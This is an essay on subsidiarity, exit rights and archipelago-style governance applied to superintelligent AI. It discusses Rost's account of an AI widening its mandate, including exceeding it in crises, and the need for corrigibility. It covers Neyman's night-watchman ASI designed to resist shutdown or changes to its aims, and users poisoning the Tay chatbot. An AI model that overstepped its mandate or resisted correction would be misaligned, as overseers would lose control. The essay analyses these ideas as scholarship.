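When no noise travels between the towns, deciding alone gives the best outcome, as Oates's theorem implies. At s = 4, the towns lose 40 by deciding alone, because each ignores the other's sleep. They lose 50 under the best uniform rule, 3 concerts each, because it suits neither town. The two approaches do equally well at s = 6. At s = 8 the uniform rule is clearly better, although it allows each town only one concert.

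Whenever noise carries between the towns, jointly choosing a separate number of concerts for each town beats both other options. At s = 4, the best plan is no concerts in Easton and 6 in Weston. A spillover is therefore a reason for the towns to decide together, but not to follow the same rule.

The totals don't show how the losses are divided between the towns. At s = 4, when each town decides alone, Easton loses 32 and Weston loses 8. The coordinated plan lowers these losses to 28 and 4, so both towns would agree to it. The uniform rule lowers Easton's loss to 13 but raises Weston's to 37, so Weston would block it if it had a veto.

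That result depends on what happens if the towns fail to agree. If every concert needs the other town's consent, they start with no concerts and a loss of 4 for Easton and 64 for Weston. Unless Weston can pay Easton, the only concerts both towns would accept are 2 in Easton and 1 in Weston. The total loss is then 61, much worse than if each town had ignored the other. If the affected-only rule is applied this strictly, it can do more harm than the spillovers it prevents.

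Oates's theorem also assumes that a central government must treat every area alike. Governments often do, because they don't know what each place wants and because voters resent special treatment. In 2003 the economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate dropped this assumption and modelled a central legislature that could give each district a different level of public goods. In their model, the drawback of central control came from politics, because legislators might favour their own districts or spend too much.

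### Levels of control over AI systems

Some AI researchers would divide control over AI systems among levels in a similar way. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a company build one general model, which communities and app developers would copy and adapt. The company would stay responsible for basic safety, ethics and legality. Each community would settle the rest by writing rules or training its copy on how members react to it. A comedy-writing assistant for a religious country could then avoid jokes that one for a secular country would tell.

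Leibo and colleagues want "groups of all shapes and sizes" to have the means to decide matters for themselves, but they limit what a smaller group can decide for a larger one. If someone sets up an assistant to use racist slurs in private, that is a self-regarding matter, but the setting shouldn't apply when the assistant talks to other people, because the wider group's norms govern those conversations.

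A community's version of an AI may not reflect what most of its members want. Leibo and colleagues expect many members to leave the work of correcting a shared AI to others, since everyone benefits from the corrections whether or not they help. A small organised group can then have a large influence. In 2016, for example, some users deliberately taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to write offensive messages. A community can also deliberately choose a harmful version. Leibo and colleagues imagine an extremist network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust, and they think there is no single answer to whether the company behind the original model should step in.

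*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), by several of the same researchers, adds that authority over AI should be spread across users, developers, platforms and regulators, with some overlap. It rejects the assumption that people would eventually agree on values if they reasoned long enough. It also acknowledges that a community's norms affect outsiders, as when a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding or a social media company applies its rules to billions of people. Courts, legislatures and negotiation would have to settle these conflicts. Outsiders could pursue a dispute, but they would have less power than under the affected-only rule, which requires their agreement.

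Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, distinguish preventing harm from helping people to live well. They think a central authority might manage to prevent harm, but that any central attempt to help people live well would become paternalistic or authoritarian, because knowledge about what makes a life good is spread among millions of people. They therefore think communities should be free to adapt shared models and to leave arrangements that don't suit them. For example, a parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity and add it to a general model.

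The division is sensible, but people disagree about where safety ends and the good life begins. Laukkonen and colleagues describe how OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people around the world about its Model Spec and changed some parts in response. OpenAI rejected requests for custom political content and erotica because of the risks. Some people would say adults should make those choices themselves. Whoever controls safety can take over other decisions by calling them safety decisions. The homeschooling package raises the opposite worry, because the parent chooses it and the child has to live with it.

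Krier describes a simpler arrangement of three layers, nested like Russian dolls. The law is the outermost. Within it, companies that provide AI agents set their own terms, and customers who dislike the terms can go elsewhere. Within the law and those terms, each agent works for its user. Krier says there could be more layers, but these three give a clear order of priority, so a user's instruction cannot authorise fraud, and a company may refuse requests that the law allows.

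This order doesn't protect lower levels the way subsidiarity does, because a legislature can make a rule for users or companies without first showing that they have failed. Bystanders also depend almost entirely on the law. If a farmer asks an agent to dam a stream, the 25 people who use the water can stop the dam only if the law gives them a right to the water or the provider has chosen to protect them.

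### When a superintelligence does everything better

Subsidiarity usually keeps power local because a distant authority is often worse at the job. Rost asks what happens if the higher authority is a superintelligence. To give the arrangement a fair chance, Rost assumes that the AI at least tries to carry out its mandate. The mandate covers a limited field, such as checking that countries keep a treaty. Lower levels decide everything else, people can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and its authority lapses unless they renew it.

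The principle can still move decisions upwards, because a higher level can claim a task by showing that lower levels lack the capacity for it. Rost argues that if the AI is better at almost everything, it can show this for more and more tasks. A rule meant to restrain the higher level then justifies its continued expansion.

Rost describes three ways an AI's role could widen. Legislatures may see the AI do well at one task and freely give it another. In a crisis, the AI may go beyond its mandate, and people may approve afterwards because it worked. And since few problems stay within one field, an AI good at finding connections can always find a reason to widen its role. An AI that forecasts floods could do better if it also ran the dams, and better still if it also decided where people may build.

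For free handovers, Rost suggests constitutional limits that are hard to change; for crises, a plan agreed beforehand; and for unclear boundaries, an independent judge. Rome planned for crises by allowing the appointment of a dictator for at most six months, and Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days in 458 BC. But Rost notes that the office worked because a dictator was only somewhat more powerful than his fellow citizens and had to live among them afterwards. An independent judge would also struggle if the only convincing analysis of the boundary came from the AI.

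The economic case for local control is also weaker. A superintelligence that knew what Easton and Weston wanted could set no concerts in one and 6 in the other, without imposing a uniform rule. Where a town's choice affected no one outside it, the AI could copy what the town would have chosen. Judged only on effectiveness, the AI would never do worse than the towns and would often do better.

However, the argument from effectiveness assumes that the better intelligence is at the higher level. If each town had its own highly capable AI, as Leibo and colleagues' proposal might allow, the lowest level could handle far more than it can now. Rost considers only a single AI at the higher level, and accepts that several AIs checking one another could change parts of the analysis. With capable AI at every level, the main reason to move a decision upwards would be a spillover. That would limit the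 expansion, provided the towns controlled their AIs. If they all rented the same model from one company, the company would in effect be a higher level.

The wording of the EU test also helps, because the lower level only has to do the job sufficiently. A town that runs its library well enough keeps it, even if the alternative would be much better. But people's standard for what is sufficient would probably rise. If a town's clinic misses 5% of cancers and no clinic does better, everyone accepts that rate. Once an AI misses only 0.1%, few patients would call 5% good enough.

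### Whether self-government is an answer

Føllesdal's other justification applies regardless of which level is more capable. As Rost puts it, communities may legitimately prefer to govern themselves even when a higher level would get better results, because taking part in local decisions is valuable in itself.

How far this goes depends on whether self-government is a right or one good to weigh among others. Suppose Easton and Weston together value deciding for themselves at 10. At s = 4, they should turn down an AI that would coordinate their concerts, because it would reduce their losses by only 8. If it would reduce them by 1,000, then by the same reasoning they should accept. As the AI improves, its benefits eventually exceed any fixed value, so self-government can justify refusing a superintelligence only if it is a right, like a patient's right to refuse an operation however good the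 surgeon is.

This is plausible for matters that stay within the town, since a town can be entitled to run its library even if it runs it imperfectly. It is much less plausible where the town's choices harm outsiders, because Weston's right to govern itself doesn't entitle it to decide how well people in Easton sleep. An AI that could trace every small effect on outsiders could therefore reopen almost any local decision. To prevent this, the right would need a threshold below which outsiders have to put up with the effects, and someone other than the AI would have to set it.

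The right also can't prevent voluntary handovers. If a town votes to let the AI run its waterworks, anyone who forbids this in the name of self-government is overruling the town. Yet a series of such votes can leave little for the town to govern. Suppose the town has a 5% chance each year of handing over any given service it still runs. If it never takes one back, it will have handed over about 64% of its services after 20 years and 92% after 50. If it also has a 5% chance each year of taking back any given service it has handed over, the share run by the AI settles at about half.

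Making it easy to take services back may therefore matter more than making them hard to hand over. Each handover could expire after a few years unless the town votes again. The town would also have to keep some people who know how to run the waterworks, or it couldn't act on a vote to take them back. Keeping these people costs money every year and looks wasteful while the AI performs well, so councils will be tempted to stop paying for them.

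Finally, someone has to enforce the right. Rost points out that limits on the AI's role must hold even when it can show that exceeding them would help. This requires corrigibility, meaning that the AI accepts correction and shutdown even though it could resist. Nobody has demonstrated a method that guarantees corrigibility in a system much more capable than its overseers. For local matters that people want to keep, self-government is a good answer to Rost's argument only if the AI is corrigible, because otherwise the AI could overrule the towns whenever it chose.

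Even a secure right of this kind would belong to the town, not to each resident. A resident who voted for the AI to run the clinic and lost has to use a worse clinic because the neighbours value their independence. For that person, the town's right to govern itself may be worth less than the freedom to move to another town.

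## Separate communities with a right to leave

An archipelago is a whole society based on that freedom to move. People who want the same kind of life found a community and write its rules. Others may join if they like the rules and leave if they stop liking them. The community can then make most decisions without asking every member, because joining and staying take the place of agreeing to each decision. For example, a resident who hates a new curfew can't veto it, but can move to a community without one.

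Forming separate communities avoids much of the trouble with unanimity, because people who would have vetoed a rule can leave or never join. But people can't sort themselves perfectly. Suppose they disagree about 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether to allow alcohol. There are more than a million possible sets of answers, so if 8 billion people were spread evenly among them, each set would have about 7,600 supporters. With 33 questions, there would be more possible communities than people. Real opinions tend to cluster, which helps, but nearly everyone would still live under some rules they dislike.

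### Three designs

Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* ends with a thought experiment in which you could create any world you liked and fill it with people, each of whom could leave for a world of their own making. A world would last only if nobody in it could think of another lasting world they preferred. You couldn't make yourself a king who exploits everybody, because your subjects would leave for a copy of your world without you in it. Worlds would also compete for members, so each person could demand about as much as their presence was worth to the others.

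Nozick noticed that a creator could get around the right to leave by making people who wanted nothing more than to be slaves in the creator's world, and so would never leave. He therefore forbade creators to set up a world in a way that they know will make its people want to stay.

Nobody can actually create worlds, so Nozick proposed what he called a framework for utopia: many communities, each with its own rules, which people may join if the members admit them and leave if they wish. He doubted that one kind of community could be best for everyone. Even if one were, he thought people would be more likely to find it by trying out many than by designing one in advance. Communities could restrict books or sexual behaviour, although he thought a state had no right to. They could also refuse exemptions, so a commune that shares all its income could tell a member who wants to keep their wages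 to share them or leave.

Nozick's central authority would stop communities from invading one another, judge disputes they couldn't settle peacefully, and enforce each person's right to leave. He left open how this right applies to people whose community paid for their education in return for a promise to work there, people who have committed a crime, and people with a family to support. He thought children must somehow learn what other communities exist, but recognised that some communities would want to keep this from them. He also set aside the problem of controlling the central authority, because he had "nothing special to add" to what others had written about it.

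Chandran Kukathas, in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), gives the centre an even smaller role. In *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, a review of the book, Norton (2003) explains that many liberals at the time wanted minority groups to have special rights to protect their cultures but also to respect their members' freedoms. Kukathas would instead give minorities no special rights but let them run themselves as illiberally as they liked, provided that members could leave. In his metaphor, the liberal society is the sea and its associations are the islands. Norton adds that this freedom to associate is valuable even to people who don't care about freedom, because it lets them live by their beliefs with others who share them.

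Kukathas imagines overlapping, competing authorities with none in overall charge. Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005) notes his sympathy with some forms of anarchism, though he doesn't rule out every role for a state. Kukathas admits that some communities would leave children illiterate or deny them ordinary medical care. He argues that a state powerful enough to prevent this could also impose its own mistakes on everyone, and that many small tyrannies are less dangerous than one large one.

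The blogger Scott Alexander's version, *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), starts with a wizard who reveals a chain of uninhabited islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to found a colony. Conservative Christians, libertarians, social justice activists and dieters who want to avoid free doughnuts all set off to live by their own rules. The wizard then organises a united government for the islands, called UniGov.

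The table compares what the three centres would do.

| Design | Aggression | Spillovers | Leaving | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Prevents invasions and seizures | Judges disputes that communities can't settle | Enforces the right to leave, with hard cases unresolved | Ensures that they learn of other communities |
| Kukathas | Keeps the peace, if there is a state at all | Relies mostly on mutual toleration | Protects the right to leave, however much leaving costs | Leaves them to their communities |
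| Alexander | Keeps an army against invaders | Stops dangerous pollution and unwanted media | Provides free transport and punishes interference | Regulates their upbringing and teaches a compulsory class |

### How much the centre has to do

Alexander writes that UniGov "does very very little". But the whole arrangement depends on it, and its duties make a long list:

- It defeats any community that invades another.
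- It stops emissions that would harm other communities, by force if necessary.
- It keeps media and technology out of communities that don't want them.
- It flies out anyone who asks to leave, and destroys a city that tries to stop them.
- It sets strict laws on child-rearing, and teaches every child about the other communities and how to get to them.
- It charges extra tax to people who use a high-tax community's schools and then move away to avoid paying for them.
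- It runs a capital city that admits anyone.

Several of these duties require the kind of judgment that the archipelago was supposed to make unnecessary. Alexander starts from the idea that people can describe almost anything they dislike as an indirect harm. One side says that accepting homosexuality spreads disease, and the other that religious schools lead to hate crimes. If the two sides live apart, neither has to win this argument. But UniGov still has to decide which effects of one community on another count as harm, and what amounts to pressure on someone to stay.

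UniGov also has to write the compulsory class, which Alexander says should give children a basic view of the world free of brainwashing. A community that believes outside ideas endanger its children's souls would regard the class as brainwashing. Alexander lets every community decide how much contact it has with the outside, except that it can't refuse the UniGov teacher. I think he is right to make this exception, because a right to leave is of little use to people who don't know that other places exist. But it means that everyone has to live under UniGov's answer to one of the questions that divide them most.

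Nozick would also have children learn about alternatives, but he rejected compulsory information programmes for adults deciding whether to join a community. He thought a free system would let someone give up the right to leave by selling themselves into slavery. Under UniGov, a master who held someone to such a contract would be guilty of coercion. Kukathas, in an earlier essay, called the right to leave inalienable, but a minimal state might not be strong enough to enforce it inside a closed community.

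### An AI that keeps the peace

A superintelligence might do some of the centre's work better than a human government could. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025), the alignment researcher Eric Neyman proposes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) with a deliberately narrow job. The name comes from the night-watchman state, a term Nozick popularised for a government that only protects people from violence, theft and similar wrongs. Neyman imagines that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence and that researchers have learned how to make one trustworthy. The leading powers then agree to build a night-watchman AI whose main task is to keep the peace.

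The superintelligence would prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would warn Russia that the attack would fail and then, if necessary, destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. It would have to watch the world to do this, though Neyman wants the surveillance to be as light as possible. It would also stop or inspect the development of rival superintelligences, and resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims except by a procedure agreed in advance. As it improved itself, it could allow other AIs to become more capable too.

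Some of its other duties would go well beyond keeping the peace, such as preventing extortion in negotiations between countries, dictatorships that use AI to make themselves permanent, and early claims to outer space. Neyman compares such claims to an imaginary treaty of 1700 in which England gives up Canada in exchange for the rest of the galaxy. The governments of the time couldn't have spoken for later generations and wouldn't have known what they were giving away.

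Countries would deal with ordinary murders and disputes. They would also decide whether to form a world government and, eventually, how to use the resources of space. When the night-watchman's instructions were unclear, a panel of people or AIs might interpret them, much as courts interpret laws. Neyman also suggests the AI could simulate such a panel, or work out what bargain the world's major powers would reach. Those powers would have to reach a consensus to change the AI's duties or retire it. Neyman doesn't want the rules to name the United States or China, since they may not matter much in a hundred years.

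This would be only part of an archipelago. The night-watchman would protect countries from one another, but its duties don't include helping people leave a country or teaching children about the other countries, so a government that closed its borders might not break any rules. One commenter asked who could intervene if a state brutally oppressed its citizens, or if a persecuted region tried to secede. Giving the AI Alexander's longer list of duties would address this, but governments that keep people in by force would then have a strong reason to reject the plan.

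The affected-only rule would also require far more agreement than Neyman does. Everyone alive would be subject to the night-watchman, but Neyman requires only the major powers to accept it. He says that winning China's support might require an exception allowing it to invade Taiwan, though he would regret this. The people of Taiwan could not veto that exception. Like Yudkowsky's Sysop, the night-watchman would protect people from many later impositions, but most of those people would have had no say in its creation.

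Commenters also worried about how countries would negotiate once war is impossible. A country's bargaining power depends on what would happen if the talks failed, and today that sometimes means war. Suppose two countries disagree about who may mine an asteroid. If the night-watchman lets whoever arrives first keep it, the country with better rockets has little reason to compromise. If nobody may touch it without an agreement, the weaker country can block any mining and demand a large share. On Earth, existing property could serve as the starting point, but hardly anyone owns anything in space. So the powers might have to settle some of the hardest questions before switching on the AI, although Neyman hopes to postpone them.

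Another worry was that a superintelligence working for one country could use propaganda to damage another's culture without using force. The night-watchman could forbid this, but it would have to distinguish illegitimate influence from ordinary persuasion. UniGov faces the same problem when a community asks it to keep out unwanted media. A mistake could be worse here, since an AI that decides which ideas may cross borders has considerable control over what people believe.

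Another commenter thought that any single body with a worldwide monopoly on force would be alarmingly close to a global dictatorship. The commenter preferred a future that emphasised freedom and faster progress on defensive technology, but was open to several night-watchmen with separate territories, so that people could move to one that suited them. A 2026 proposal takes this idea much further, with a night-watchman in every star system. Separate territories would give people some choice of night-watchman, but would also bring back the danger that one territory will develop something that threatens the rest.

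### A private world for each person

In a 2021 discussion about how an AI should combine different people's values, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy suggested that it could build a private utopia for each person, as isolated from the others as that person wanted. The AI could create any number of new people to live in each one, and existing people who agreed on a shared utopia could live together. Kosoy offered this as a lower bound on how well things could go, rather than as an ideal.

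Wei Dai, who had started the discussion, wasn't sure how isolated utopias would work when competition for status is such a large part of people's lives. He also worried that people would fill their worlds with simulated enemies to punish or simulated inferiors to lord it over. Kosoy replied that nobody would be allowed to simulate an existing person without that person's consent. People could still create inferiors, which Kosoy agreed could be bad but much preferred to human extinction.

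Dai asked why the consent rule would survive. If a large group wanted to simulate a particular person to punish them, and only that person and a few others objected, the AI might make an exception to the rule when combining everyone's wishes.

A simple version shows why this is a serious problem. Suppose the AI picks the option with the highest product of everyone's gains, counting death as zero. A man's life is worth 10 to him if the AI leaves him alone and 1 if it punishes him. Each of his enemies values their own life at 10 if the AI leaves the man alone and 15 if it punishes him. The AI would leave him alone if he had five enemies but punish him if he had six.

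Kosoy answered with a method that has two rounds of bargaining. In the first, the AI replaces each person's real preferences, u, with

(Dᵢu)(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y) = the highest value of u(xᵢ, x′, y) over all possible x′

Here xᵢ is what person i experiences, x₋ᵢ is what everyone else experiences, and y is everything that nobody can observe. The formula scores each outcome as if other people's experiences were whatever person i would like them to be. Each enemy's score is therefore 15 whether or not the AI punishes the man. Only his own score depends on what happens to him, so the AI leaves him alone.

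The second round uses people's real preferences, but it starts from the result of the first, and nobody has to accept anything worse than that result. The man can therefore refuse to be punished, however many enemies he has. People can still make trades that help everyone. For example, Alice and Bob can each give up something in their own world that disgusts the other, if neither cares much about keeping it.

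This is close to a mathematical version of Dworkin's proposal to ignore external preferences, and it gives each person almost a veto over their own life. But its designer decided in advance that nosy preferences don't count in the first round. The man's enemies might call this an imposition. I suspect Kosoy would accept that charge, having said that it is better to tolerate disagreeable things happening far away than to let other people control one's own life.

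Another participant, Joe Collman, found a gap in the method. An enemy might want to experience the man's suffering in such detail that the enemy's own experience would contain a suffering copy of him. The first round leaves each person's own experiences as they are, so it wouldn't remove this wish. Kosoy hoped a more advanced theory could exclude such copies, but didn't yet have one.

People the AI creates would be in a worse position. Kosoy's bargain includes only people alive when the AI starts, so people created later would be protected only if existing people wanted them to be. Someone could create servants who love serving, a loophole that Nozick closed. Private worlds may remove most spillovers among people alive today, but partly by letting them create others who have no power to refuse.

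### Whether staying amounts to consent

Staying shows only that a person prefers their community to the best alternative after accounting for the cost of leaving, not that they agree to everything the community does. Suppose living in a village is worth €3,000 more to a resident than living in the next-best place, and leaving would cost her the equivalent of €20,000. The village could then make a decision that costs her almost €23,000 and she would still stay, so if staying counted as consent, she would have consented to that loss.

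Nozick saw part of this problem. He wrote that "If you don't like it here, don't join" has more force than telling someone to leave, because a person who has spent years in a place has friends and a history there. He suggested that people could sign a contract when they join, requiring the community to compensate them if it changes certain rules. The money could help them leave. This would protect adults who foresee the change, but not people born into the community, who had no chance to sign a contract before becoming members.

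Leaving can also mean losing everything a person has worked for. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that a Hutterite colony, where members own all property in common, owed nothing to members it had expelled for joining another church. A colony might not survive if it had to pay a share to everyone who left, but paying nothing can keep members from leaving after they have stopped believing in it.

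Alexander himself doubts that the archipelago is a practical solution to real problems. Americans who dislike their government could move to Canada, or more easily to another state, but few people move for political reasons, which he attributes to their ties to property, friends, family and jobs. He still thinks that societies should go some way towards the archipelago, for instance through online groups that people can join without leaving home.

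### People raised without real alternatives

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin made the best-known objection to relying on a right to leave, arguing in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to. In many patriarchal communities, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young and are raised to believe they rank below men. By the time a woman could legally leave, she may have children, no income and little idea how to live anywhere else. She may also love her religion and her family and want to stay and be treated fairly, which Okin thought she was entitled to.

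Kukathas replies that people who would lose a lot by leaving are still free to leave, though the loss may affect their decision. He describes Fatima, the wife of a Malaysian fisherman, who has never considered living any other way. In his view she is free as long as nobody makes her act against her conscience, even though she didn't choose her life from a range of options. In *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013), he again treats membership as voluntary as long as people want to stay. He also distrusts the alternative of letting the state decide which ways of life are free enough. The state can harm the people it tries to help. If it sends a woman's husband to prison, for example, she may lose her home and her relatives' support.

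In *Living According to Conscience*, Baccarini and Perhat (2021) share Kukathas's wish to protect conscience but argue that the freedom to leave a community doesn't protect it well enough. One reason to agree is that someone who comes to doubt the community's religion may have to choose between pretending to believe and losing everyone they know.

Even if Kukathas is right that Fatima is free, it doesn't follow that she has agreed to anything. If her village asked an AI to drain the lagoon where her family fishes, the AI couldn't infer whether she accepts the plan from the fact that she has never thought of leaving. His argument is about when outsiders may interfere with a community. The affected-only rule requires a particular person's agreement to a particular action, so the AI would still have to ask her.

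Outsiders can also be too quick to assume that somebody's choice isn't their own. In *Varied Moral World*, a reply to an earlier essay by Okin, Bhikhu Parekh describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who freely wore headscarves, partly to reassure their parents that school wouldn't corrupt them and partly to show boys at school how they wished to be treated. Many French feminists saw the headscarves only as a sign of subordination. An AI that overruled such girls for their own good would make the same mistake with much more power.

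### People no community will admit

A right to leave is also worth little to someone who has nowhere to go. Communities need some power to refuse newcomers, or a convent would have to admit men. But under Nozick's model, a community admits someone only if its members gain at least as much as they give up. Suppose a man needs medical care that costs €50,000 a year and could pay €30,000 a year in taxes. Any community that admitted him would lose €20,000 a year, so every community might turn him away, and the model's rules would allow it.

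Alexander's answer is the capital, which has to take everyone. This guarantees people somewhere to go, but the capital would fill up with people every other community had rejected, some of them violent. The other communities would have to help pay for it, and they might not want to pay much. If the capital became miserable, the threat of leaving for it would not worry rulers elsewhere.

Capable AI could weaken the protection that a right to leave provides. Alexander argues that oppressors will relent when their workers can leave, because they need people to run the factories. If AI runs the factories, a ruler may lose nothing when people leave, and other communities may gain nothing by taking them in. Communities would then compete for members only where people wanted one another's company, or where someone paid communities to accept them.

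### What an AI could make easier

An AI could make leaving easier in practice. It could compare thousands of communities, warn a family about rules they would hate, find them housing and translate for them until they learned the language. It could help people with rare combinations of views meet and start a new community. By making medical care cheaper, it might also make communities more willing to admit sick people. But if a community supplied the only AI its members could use, the community could hide these options from them. Members would need an independent adviser, and some communities would see that adviser as the kind of outside influence they had moved away to avoid.

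Many of the costs of leaving aren't practical. Suppose €5,000 of the villager's €20,000 is for transport and finding a new job, and the rest is what she would lose by seeing less of her parents and friends. If an AI eliminated the practical costs, the village could still impose nearly €15,000 of harm on her before she left. Video calls and cheap travel might reduce that further, but they wouldn't help if her family refused to speak to her, and an AI can't make people welcome a neighbour they don't want.

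The hardest problem is that people form their preferences inside a community. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about age 14. More than four in five Amish children later join the church as adults. This may mean that they like the life they know, or that their schooling has left them unprepared for any other, and the figure alone is not enough to tell which. Telling them more about the outside world at 18 might not change much, because they would judge it by the values they already had.

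A superintelligence might be able to predict what each child would want after each possible upbringing, but the predictions wouldn't show which set of wants was the child's own. A community could use them to choose the schooling that makes children most likely to stay, and UniGov could use them to design a class that makes children most likely to leave. Nozick's rule against knowingly making people want to stay worked in a thought experiment, where creators could leave such wishes out. Parents have to raise their children in some way, and if an AI predicted the results, even parents who did nothing unusual would know how their choices would shape what their children wanted.

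## Whether a superintelligence's actions could stay local

Separate communities can leave one another alone only if most of what happens in each one stays there. Requiring agreement only from the people an AI's action affects depends on the same condition. An action can affect outsiders physically, change prices, shift power, spread knowledge, or raise moral concern about what happens inside a community. A superintelligence could act on a much larger scale than any village does now, so all five effects would matter more.

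### Heat and weather

Most physical effects fade with distance, and good engineering can prevent many of them. For example, a greenhouse could recycle its water and barely affect the river.

Heat is harder to contain, because nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up warming its surroundings. People now use about 20 trillion watts. If AI raised that a hundredfold, the heat would come to about 4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar power would add less, since the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway. Together, the machines could heat the whole planet even if every village had agreed to its own.

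Small disturbances can also grow. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a weather simulation from a printout that rounded 0.506127 to 0.506, and the simulated weather soon looked nothing like the first run. The real atmosphere is chaotic too. If a disturbance doubles every day, one with a millionth of a storm's strength will match the storm in 20 days. So a lorry that an AI sends out today will change next season's weather on other continents.

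A change in the weather alters which children people conceive, as do the delays caused by the greenhouse's lorries. Derek Parfit asked how many people could truly say that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. Given enough time, a single lorry journey would probably change who is born. If every physical effect counts, almost any action affects nearly everyone conceived more than a few months later.

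Philosophers have discussed this mainly as a problem for consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Lenman argues that we can foresee only a tiny part of an action's consequences, which gives us almost no evidence about which action is best overall.

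Hilary Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that much of this ignorance is harmless. Helping someone across the road could lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so could walking past, and we have no reason to think either more likely. She is more worried by cases where there are real reasons on both sides. Giving out malaria nets, for instance, saves children, but it may also change the size of the population, and it is hard to say in which direction or whether the change would be good.

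A defender of the affected-only rule can use Greaves's first point. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, or roughly one person in 7,000. The lorry changes who dies next year but hardly changes anyone's chance of being among them, so nobody has a particular reason to object.

This works only if the AI compares each person's overall prospects with and without the action. Richens and colleagues' measure of counterfactual harm would count the chance that the lorry indirectly causes an accident that kills you, and ignore the equal chance that the lorry saves you. But an AI that could always offset a person's risks against their possible gains could gamble with their savings without asking, as long as the odds were fair. So the AI should offset only effects that nobody can foresee or steer.

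### Prices and jobs

A community that sells what its AI makes will lower prices elsewhere, and some outsiders will lose sales or wages, whether or not the rule counts such losses. Keeping the products at home would affect outsiders too. Suppose a town of 5,000 people buys €50 million of goods and services a year from elsewhere. If its AI learns to make all of them, the town's suppliers lose €50 million in annual sales. If ten thousand such towns did the same, their suppliers would lose €500 billion a year.

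Better engineering doesn't help the suppliers, who lose out because the AI is good at making things. A town could spread the change over ten years to give its suppliers time to find other customers, or pay them during the transition. A country could limit how much AI-made produce a town may export, which would protect distant farmers at the expense of their customers. Most of these decisions would belong to a government rather than to the town or its AI.

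### Power that nobody uses

A community whose AI is much stronger than its neighbours' makes those neighbours less secure, even if the AI never threatens anyone. James Fearon's 1995 work on why countries fight helps explain this.

Suppose two towns share a river worth 100 to whoever controls it, and a fight would cost each town 10. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects to gain 40 from fighting, so neither will accept a settlement worth less than 40. Then one town gets an AI that raises its chance of winning to 95%. That town now expects to gain 85 from fighting, so the other can get at most 15 from a settlement. The weaker town has lost at least 25 even though nobody has done anything to it.

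The weaker town may respond by building a stronger AI, which makes the first town less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Arms control sometimes eases it, because inspectors can count missiles. An AI is harder to inspect, since the skill it uses to find and repair flaws in its own town's software also lets it break into the neighbours'. Giving both towns equally capable AIs would restore the balance, and a night-watchman like the one Neyman proposes could prevent a fight.

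If making people less secure counts as affecting them, a superintelligence affects practically everyone before it does anything, and its owners would need the whole world's agreement to switch it on. If it doesn't count, the people under threat have no veto until an attack is under way, when a veto would be useless.

### Discoveries made in a laboratory

Some discoveries change other people's security as soon as somebody makes them. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which the internet relies. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. They don't affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand attacks by quantum computers.

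The tests took place on the companies' own computers, but the consequences spread well beyond them. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US security agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to the new standards. It also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Changing the encryption now can't protect messages that someone has already copied.

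An executive order in June gave US agencies until 2035 to finish changing over. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

The news affected people too, although the companies had published no method of attack. Bitcoin relies on cryptography, and *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that its price fell almost 14% the day after the agencies' warning, then recovered to about 8% down. Investors were also worried about interest rates and other risks, so the warning may not explain the whole fall. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that shares in cybersecurity companies soared.

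The companies have tried to contain the discovery by restricting access to it, withholding their methods and adding safeguards to their models. These measures delay its spread, but probably not by much. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, and others now know there are weaknesses to find.

It is hard to see how the affected-only rule could have applied, because nearly everyone who uses the internet had something at stake. Before the tests, nobody knew what people would be consenting to. Afterwards, a request for consent sent to billions of people would also have reached attackers, and a refusal couldn't have made the researchers forget what they had learned. It also isn't clear that the discovery harmed people. They are worse off than if nobody had ever found the weaknesses, but better off than if a criminal had found them first. For such research, it would be more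 practical to decide in advance what an AI may investigate and who should hear about the results first.

### Persuasion at a distance

An AI can also affect outsiders by changing their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation of about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

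The AI was also better at raising money. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a professional fundraiser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, while talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

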